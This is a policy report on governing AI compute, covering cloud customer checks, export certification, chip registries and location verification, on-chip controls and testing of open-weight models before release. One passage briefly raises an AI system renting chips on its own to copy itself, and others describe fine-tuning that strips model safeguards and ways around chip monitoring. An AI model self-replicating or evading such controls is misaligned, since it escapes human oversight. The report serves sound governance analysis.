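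10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁷ chip-hours

The threshold is about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 35 million and 55 million chip-hours. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

They don't expect this to surprise many customers. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and most customers will use either far less than the threshold or clearly more. The running total includes experiments and failed attempts, so it may be two to four times the compute of the final training run. Some customers would therefore have to complete the checks even though their final run was well below the threshold.

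For the check, the customer would provide proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors. It would also give the nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and of every *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare these details with government registers and ask in general terms what the computing is for. Egan and Heim add that requiring a legitimate legal entity behind each account could stop an AI system from renting chips on its own, for example to make copies of itself.

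The provider would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles set by the government and report any match. Warning signs could include a sanctions listing, funding from an unclear source, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. After approving a customer, the provider would continue to monitor for changes, such as usage that looks like training when the customer had planned only to run a finished model. It would keep records of both accepted and refused customers.

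Banks' experience suggests that few companies comply with such duties unless there are penalties. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines and rewards for whistleblowers, because a government with little technical expertise might not notice that a provider was skipping the checks.

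### What providers can do, and what they can see

Heim and colleagues want providers to take on four roles that go beyond KYC checks alone. As *securers*, providers protect AI systems and the data centres that host them. As *record keepers*, they collect information that helps officials understand who is using large amounts of compute. As *verifiers*, they check whether customers' activities match the rules, and as *enforcers*, they act against customers who break them. Executive Order 14110 began to establish only the record-keeping role.

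The security role matters for small providers too. A developer might protect its own offices carefully but rent chips from a firm whose servers are easy to break into. If someone stole the model from those servers, a record of who had rented them would not undo the theft.

Without opening customers' files, providers know the type and number of chips, how the chips are networked, how long the customer used them, who paid, and how much data went in and out. In 2023, Egan and Heim warned that providers cannot always tell from these details whether a customer is training a model or running one. A few months later, Heim and colleagues were more confident that providers could. Even if they are right, providers still cannot tell from these details what the work is for.

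Many customers also prevent their provider from seeing what they are computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware isolates data even while a program is using it, so that the cloud company's staff cannot read it. Customers can also keep their own encryption keys. Egan and Heim hope that customers will eventually be able to prove how they used their chips without revealing their code or data, but they describe the methods for doing this as undeveloped.

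### Legal limits on monitoring

The US Constitution may also limit what the government can require of providers. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) considers it constitutional to make providers report objective figures, such as the computing power used or the length of a training run. Lu has serious doubts about requiring them to report customers' data or subjective judgements about that data.

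The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud company is private, but Lu argues that courts may treat it as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers' data. Companies need identities and usage figures for billing and fraud prevention, but they have much less reason to read a customer's training data.

American courts have also held that people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu thinks this may allow the government to obtain usage figures, but not encrypted content, because the customer has taken steps to keep that from the provider. Whether customers have consented by accepting the terms of service depends on how clear and specific the terms are.

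Lu's other main argument is based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Computer code can be a form of expression, so a law that forced providers to write decryption tools would probably compel them to speak.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report a foreign customer's training run depending partly on whether the model could help hackers. It did not explain how a company would know this, so the company would have had to guess, ask the customer or look inside the customer's work.

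Lu's arguments suggest that identity checks and usage totals are legally much safer than inspecting workloads. But these arguments are about what courts might decide, and they may not hold in countries with different constitutions. Egan and Heim's scheme would mostly be legally safe by this reasoning, though its duty to report customers with "strong links" to a country of concern requires some judgement. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious activity.

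### Certification: the Data Center Validated End User programme

Certification moves much of the checking earlier. An authority examines a provider once, and a provider that passes can then do something that others need separate permission for. The United States created such a scheme for foreign data centres in October 2024.

The Validated End User programme let American suppliers ship certain goods to approved foreign companies without applying for a licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres that wanted advanced AI chips. Operators might have to describe their customers, security measures and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there.

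Approval required a review by the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*. An approved data centre could receive chips under one general authorisation. The benefit was mainly speed and certainty, which matter to a company planning a large building when it can't be sure of getting the chips to fill it.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the programme in two in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the two kinds of approval:

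- *Universal* status was for companies from the United States and certain allied countries. They could build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could install no more than 7% in any one other country.
- *National* status was open to companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries. Each approval covered particular locations and a maximum amount of computing power.

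Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that national status could give a single company more than six times the allowance for its whole country. The national allowance was about 50,000 H100s, so a company with this status could receive at least 300,000. Applicants had to review their compliance programmes and reconsider any business with arms-embargoed countries.

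It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the programme. The original version had been running for over three months before the unenforced Diffusion Rule appeared. BIS removed the programme in November 2026, so it offers a design for certification but no real evidence of how well certification works.

### The forms of approval that remain

The general Validated End User programme still exists, according to National Law Review. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need no separate licence if only preapproved companies are involved. BIS also approves some companies that design or package chips. This helps control who can have advanced chips made, but it does not certify anyone who rents them out.

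Such a list can exclude a company abruptly, as the approval of designers shows. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain favoured countries cannot qualify as "authorized". Israeli designers, for example, face immediate disruption unless they already have the separate "approved" status.

Governments can also attach security conditions to individual licences instead of certifying a company in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for some chips going to China and requires recipients to show that their security procedures are sufficient. This lets officials consider each sale, but they have to repeat the review every time.

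### Small firms, resellers and marketplaces

The full checks that Egan and Heim propose would not apply to most small rental firms, because the checks cover only services with enough chips to take a customer past the compute threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 8,000 H100s running for a year, E2E Networks would have no duties.

This exemption is deliberate. Egan and Heim accept that smaller models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but think that monitoring the compute behind every model would collect too much information to be useful. They suggest including small firms through President Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, which has no size limit. The government could use it to require a light identity check for everyone and reserve the full investigation for customers above the threshold.

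The light check would be more useful against the attacker with two rented servers, because a verified name and payment record would help the police and a list of the attacker's directors would add little. A small firm could apply the check to everyone who opens an account, without calculating anyone's total compute.

Resellers complicate identity checks because the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate *sublessors*, customers who rent capacity on to others, where relevant. The simplest rule would give the reseller the same duties as the owner and require it to keep records that the authorities can obtain. The owner could then check that the reseller carries out its duties, without having to collect the addresses of thousands of the reseller's customers.

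Some people rent out their own graphics cards through online marketplaces. Requiring each owner to check renters' identities would be hard to enforce, and a person with two cards lacks the means to investigate a foreign company. A marketplace that opens the accounts and handles the payments is better able to do these checks. It could verify both the renter and the owner, and add up what each renter uses across many machines. A rule that applied only to owners above a certain size would miss this combined use, because almost every owner would be below the threshold. Where no company runs the marketplace, a regulator would have to find another participant who could carry out the checks.

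A regulator would also have to find the small firms, and chip sellers can help. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* describes BIS guidance telling sellers to watch for sudden increases in orders, residential addresses and buyers whose data centres lack suitable infrastructure. These signs are useful for spotting smuggling, but a legitimate start-up could easily show one of them.

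### Where to put the threshold

Imagine a customer who rents 300 H100s from each of four unrelated firms for a year. Each firm supplies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and together they supply:

4 × 300 × (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A rule could require identity checks when a customer uses 10²⁵ FLOP at one provider. Such a rule is cheap and easy to follow because each provider needs only its own billing records. It works well for developers who want one big cluster, but customers can avoid the checks by splitting their work among providers and staying below the threshold at each one.

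A threshold based on the customer's total computing power across all providers would cover the same customer, but somebody has to calculate that total. Competing companies may break US antitrust law if they share information about customers. Egan and Heim want official guidance or a new law to settle this, and note that US authorities have already accepted that companies can share information about cyber threats. Providers could also use *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

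A customer who uses a different company name at each provider is a harder problem. Matching the accounts would depend on identifying the real owners, and shell companies exist partly to hide them. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate suspicious companies itself, because so few customers need very large amounts of compute. That becomes much less practical at 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $14 million, and would be hopeless at 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $140,000.

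Governments could instead bar chip sellers from supplying unapproved buyers. All four firms would then have needed approval before buying chips, so the regulator would know about them and could demand their records. But the regulator would still have to add up the customer's usage across all four. Approving buyers can therefore support a threshold on total usage, but doesn't replace it.

An approval scheme needs an exemption for small orders unless officials want to examine every purchase of a few servers. That exemption is itself a threshold. For example, the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s would have let a buyer perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about twice the EU's threshold for its strictest duties.

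It would probably be most practical for every provider to do a basic identity check, and to do fuller checks on customers whose known total computing use is large. This would miss some customers who hide behind several companies, but it would leave records for investigators to compare.

### Costs and the advantage to large companies

Banking shows how expensive identity checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The Treasury unit that enforces the rules received $229 million in the 2024 budget.

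They reply that a compute scheme would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies, some of which already run similar checks to make sure they get paid. This is convincing for a scheme limited to frontier training, but it does not address the concern about small firms, because the cost is low only when the rules exclude them.

A firm that rents out 500 H100s at $2 an hour earns at most about $8.8 million a year. It could afford a compliance officer, though the expense would be a far greater burden than it would be for Microsoft. A firm with 16 chips earns at most about $280,000 at the same price, and a full-time officer could take a large part of that. Small firms therefore need a check that ordinary staff can carry out with standard software. Registration and a verified name seem manageable for them, but the full Validated End User review, which requires approvals from four departments,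 seems too demanding.

Large companies also have an interest in rules that their smaller competitors find hard to meet. Microsoft publicly proposed KYC checks for AI, which Egan and Heim regard as useful goodwill, but they warn the government to seek outside expertise so that the industry does not control its own regulator. The Diffusion Rule's certification favoured established companies more directly. Hughes Hubbard & Reed explain that companies without national status would have had to compete for what remained of their country's allowance.

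Certification could avoid some of this unfairness if its requirements rose with the size of the provider and officials had to decide on applications within a fixed time. Applicants could also share a certified data centre's security instead of building their own. But reviews take staff, and an understaffed authority would probably deal with its largest applicants first.

### Customers who move elsewhere

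Strict checks in one country may drive customers away, including honest ones who value privacy. Egan and Heim warn that a US-only scheme could make US providers less attractive and eventually weaken the US lead in cloud computing. Regulators would also lose oversight of the customers who left.

One proposal is an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to apply them. Countries could agree on common checks for large customers and treat providers in uncooperative places with more suspicion. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

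The remote-access rule of November 2026 already applies that threat to foreign data centres that refuse to identify their customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must also warn buyers that they, the buyers, will need a licence to provide restricted companies with more computing power than the rule allows.

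This gives foreign providers a reason to check their customers even where local law doesn't require them to. But a customer trying to avoid checks would look for a provider that doesn't need new American-designed chips, perhaps because it can buy from a Chinese manufacturer.

### People who own their hardware

None of these duties applies to people who run AI on hardware they already own. Egan and Heim leave open whether large technology companies should keep the same records on their own use, and think this would probably need a new presidential order. A company like Tesla could keep such records, though it would be reporting on itself. Even then, someone with two servers in an office or one graphics card at home would not be covered. A rule on approved buyers could have covered the sale of the two servers, but it would not cover a gaming card bought in a shop unless the government extended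 it to consumer hardware.

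## Tracking chips and registering smaller clusters

A university that runs its own cluster of 200 H100s has no compute provider to check its identity, but it bought the chips from someone. Measures that track chips from the factory can therefore cover hardware that owners run themselves, which compute providers' customer checks miss.

### What a chip registry records

A *chip registry* is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier and report its model, speed and memory. The seller would add the buyer's name, the date and the delivery address. If the buyer later sold the chip or moved it abroad, the registry would need a new entry with the new holder or location. When a chip wore out, the owner would have to prove it had been destroyed, because otherwise they could report it as scrap and secretly sell it.

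*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, compares a chip registry to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. According to the paper, a registry would need engineering work but no fundamental research. One difficulty is identifying each chip, since somebody could copy a stored number onto another. Tiny physical differences between chips might serve as identifiers instead, but researchers have not yet shown that this is secure.

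Resale is probably the weakest point. Manufacturers and large server companies are few and want to keep their export licences, but a bankrupt start-up that sells 24 used chips through a broker has much less to lose by not reporting the sale. If it doesn't, the registry would still list the last holder who reported, so investigators would at least know whom to ask.

### New chips and chips already sold

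In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, so registering chips at the factory would cover nearly all new AI chips. Barnett thinks registering them there would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

A registry limited to new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. If the total keeps doubling every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's figure for new capacity, chips sold after the start date would make up half the total after nine months and seven-eighths after 27 months. But the older chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, would stay off the registry unless their owners declared them. Large companies would probably declare theirs because they want to buy more chips.

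Smugglers would not register their chips, so the registry would start without those already taken to China, which Epoch AI estimates at up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators to follow. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

Chip smuggling continues despite prosecutions. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Six months later, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, described routes that were still active, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

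### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is planning something close to a national registry. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processors they bring into the country (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). He wants to keep restricted chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware, he acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips lawfully and then shipped them abroad (*Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*).

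The duty will cover only chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Malaysia doesn't seem to have set a minimum number of chips, so the duty might cover small clusters in data centres.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of importers. American officials should soon have much of this information, because shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia now require either a US licence or a monthly report.

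Malaysia also plans to collect data on electricity use, which could expose a data centre that imported thousands of chips but draws little power. However, Tom's Hardware explains that power use cannot give an accurate count of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but either may draw less, and other equipment in the building also uses power. Johari has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector could count the chips in a hall but could not tell whether they were the ones the operator had imported.

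### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip is supposed to be. *Location verification* checks whether it is there. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time until the reply arrives sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

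greatest distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow reply is only a reason to check again.

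The method looks cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer quoted in the article, thinks Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips with a software update and little work. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

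The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether 100 chips in the same city form one cluster or belong to ten separate offices. Location checks therefore can't enforce a limit on cluster size by themselves.

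### What chip makers and security researchers object to

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

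Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's objection by announcing on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers install the software on their servers, and it sends readings from the chips to Nvidia. On newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that they are genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations.

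The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is probably around 1% of the world's AI computing power. The new requirement applies to companies that rent chips out, so a foreign university or manufacturer that runs its own cluster would apparently be exempt.

A chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and a reply would then no longer prove where the chip was. They propose identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

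Location checks also have more ordinary gaps. A chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers may have it, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. Some data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet. Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Companies could comply through site inspections, signed statements or location checks like those described above. They would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

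The bill was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century.

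The Act tracks individual chips, so it would cover overseas owners whether they have eight chips or 8,000. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States. How well it works will also depend on which option companies choose, since an unreliable person could sign a false statement.

### Controls built into the chip

Locating a smuggled chip does not stop anyone from using it. Some researchers therefore want chips that count their own operations, or that stop working unless they have permission to run.

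Petrie has designed an off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls an essential part of the chip. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and an authority renews it by sending a signed digital licence. If the licence doesn't come, the chip stops working properly. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use:

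(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5% of the chip

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. A milder scheme would let an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its normal speed.

The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's basic software. The table gives the paper's ratings for the measures most relevant to small clusters.

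| Measure | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data; physical inspections | Usable now |
| Chip registry; location checks by software | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
| Location checks that resist physical tampering | Needs research and development |
| Trusted counting of operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches and remote disabling | Needs research and development |
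| Limits on networking built into chips | Speculative |

The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop trustworthy on-chip controls, and another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. The fastest schedule would therefore take five and a half years. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold, even if it fell only threefold a year.

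Chip makers object most strongly to remote disabling. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should not have "kill switches" that work without the user's consent (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). The text of the Chip Security Act says that the bill does not require kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. But Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips must verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

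Governments that import chips have their own reason to object, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's computers. Sharing that control among several governments might make it more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that on-chip controls can be breakable as long as they make cheating more expensive than complying and leave evidence if a government tampers with its chips. Even a state with an advanced laboratory could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time. This is less reassuring for small clusters, because altering 16 chips takes much less work.

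### Registering clusters above 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest threshold of any detailed proposal. MIRI's draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. This limit would help enforce the agreement's rules on training, which ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP.

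The draft sets this limit at 253,440 TPP, about 1/47 of the threshold in the American rule on remote access. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, which is close to the $560,000 calculated earlier from the price of Colossus. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP:

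10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 5.0 years

However, it could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. An unregistered cluster could therefore carry out training that requires approval, but could not complete banned training in any reasonable time.

The university with 200 H100s would have to register, and so would nearly every company that rents out AI chips. The hospital with 16 H100s would be at the limit and exempt until it bought another. With newer chips, a single server can exceed the limit. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a server with eight of them counts as about 18 H100s.

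Nobody knows how many owners this would affect, because nobody has counted small clusters. If 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters averaging 50 each, there would be 20,000 such clusters. Visiting them all annually would take 200 teams of inspectors if each team could visit 100 a year.

Owners would also have to do much more than fill in a form. A university might have to move its machines to a monitored building or rent computing power in one. Scher and colleagues accept this burden because they believe superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. A government that only wanted to know who owns the chips could require registration at the same threshold and leave the machines where they are.

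### Why memory needs its own limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in the original draft. Someone could divide a training run among many small sites, each below the limit. The draft forbade this, but an inspector who found one site would see only a permitted cluster, and its owner could deny any link to the others.

MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is what 16 H100s have. A limit on speed alone would allow a site to use chips that are relatively slow but have a lot of memory. That matters because each site usually has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a site at the memory limit could train at most:

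(1,280 × 10⁹) ÷ 16 = 80 × 10⁹, or 80 billion parameters

Covenant-72B would barely fit. The developer would have to split a larger model among sites or use a training method that needs less memory.

According to MIRI, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger scales than anyone has tried, so they are rough.

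### Whistleblowers, inspections and financial records

MIRI estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites. At about $500,000 each, 20,000 sites would require hiding about $10 billion of spending. An operation on that scale would produce invoices, loans, customs declarations and electricity bills. Technicians would also have to set up and maintain every site, and any technician could report it.

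The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It would bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the bill then went to the House of Representatives.

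Inspections can confirm what a report or a suspicious payment only suggests, but they take a lot of staff. IAPS proposes screening all chips with location checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. MIRI's plan would also let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion.

All of these measures work better against large schemes than small ones. Hiding a network of 20,000 sites requires thousands of people to keep quiet, but a group that buys two servers and runs an open-weight model on them may need only two or three people to do so, and the purchase looks like any other.

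### Coverage and intrusion

Each lower threshold adds a larger group of owners with less computing power. The prices in the table, except the gaming card's, assume about $35,000 per H100.

| Registration starts at | Price of the hardware | Owners it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $3.5 billion | A few of the largest companies |
| 758 H100s | $27 million | Medium-sized rental firms, large public supercomputers |
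| 16 H100s | $560,000 | Universities, small rental firms, many start-ups |
| One H100 | $35,000 | Small laboratories and offices |
| One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 | Gamers, designers, hobbyists |

The best size threshold for registration depends on what the government wants to prevent. Registering clusters of more than 16 H100s would make a secret large training run much harder, which may justify the burden if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. But registration is a poor way to stop misuse of existing models, because two unregistered servers are enough to run them.

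Recording sales is much less intrusive than monitoring what the chips do. A registry entry for the hospital's 16 H100s would show that it owns them but nothing about its patients. It could still help the police if somebody traced an attack to the machines. It therefore seems reasonable to record every sale of a data-centre chip, however small the order, and to keep inspections and monitoring for large clusters. The list would need protection, since corrupt officials could misuse it and companies often keep the size of their clusters secret.

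Nearly every proposal leaves out consumer cards because the trade-off between burden and benefit looks much worse for them. Reaching Scher and colleagues' limit would take 38 RTX 5090s, which together could draw about 22 kilowatts. Hardly any gamer would come near that limit. A registry of single cards would also have to cover second-hand sales, mostly by private individuals who had never heard of the registry.

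The exclusion is only partial. The Chip Security Act refers to American export classes that depend largely on a chip's speed, and the RTX 5090 is above the limit for gaming cards. Exported cards could therefore need some form of tracking unless the final law or the Commerce Department exempts them. But tracking would show only which country a card was in. To find out whether its owner was using it to run a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers.

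## Rules and safeguards that apply to the model

A government can influence which open-weight models reach home computers without monitoring those computers, because a developer has to decide to publish each model. After publication, the government can place duties on companies that distribute or run the model. It can also make attacks harder to carry out, whichever model the attacker uses.

### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

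Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, testers need to know what an open model could do after somebody has modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, by fine-tuning copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level of danger the company calls "High". Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability.

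OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results influenced the decision. The company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High, and an internal advisory group concluded that OpenAI had not done so even with its own training tools. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

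Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a similar comparison before publishing its Inkling models in 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a fine-tuning study. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company proposes opening access to more capable models in stages. A developer might first offer the model through a monitored service or to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. The developer can still withdraw the model during the earlier stages.

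Tests like these can identify a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach any legal threshold. They don't help when developers skip them, and they can miss abilities that users discover later.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open models are among the most widely used, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that could lead it to withhold some models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will test every model it plans to publish for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It will run the tests without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. The conditions for release will depend on the model's ability in each area.

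| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

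The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, so the company is largely judging itself.

Like marginal risk, the tiers are measured against a shifting baseline, so a model that would be L3 today could be L1 in a year. The policy therefore restrains DeepSeek much less when it follows other developers than when it goes first.

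Other Chinese developers have become more cautious too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. This is a recent change. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only about 31 of them (3.6%).

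### Who could make testing compulsory

The EU already requires testing of open models that exceed its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or that the Commission designates. The United States does not generally require developers to get approval before publishing weights. In a June 2026 order, the president asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

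A legislature could require developers to have an independent party test a deliberately modified copy of any capable model before they publish its weights. It could also offer developers something in return. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for regularly publishing open models that have passed independent risk evaluations.

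Neither approach would do much about a developer abroad. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8. American or European authorities can fine a company that has staff, assets or customers in their territory, but they have little power over one that has none of these and posts a file that anyone can download.

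The Chinese government has much more influence over these developers. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Ding and Anderson add that models deemed "world-leading" could face limits on deployment overseas. Because foreigners can download any published model, banning a model's export would probably mean banning the publication of its weights. The measures are still a draft, and they serve China's security interests, which may not always match other countries' interests.

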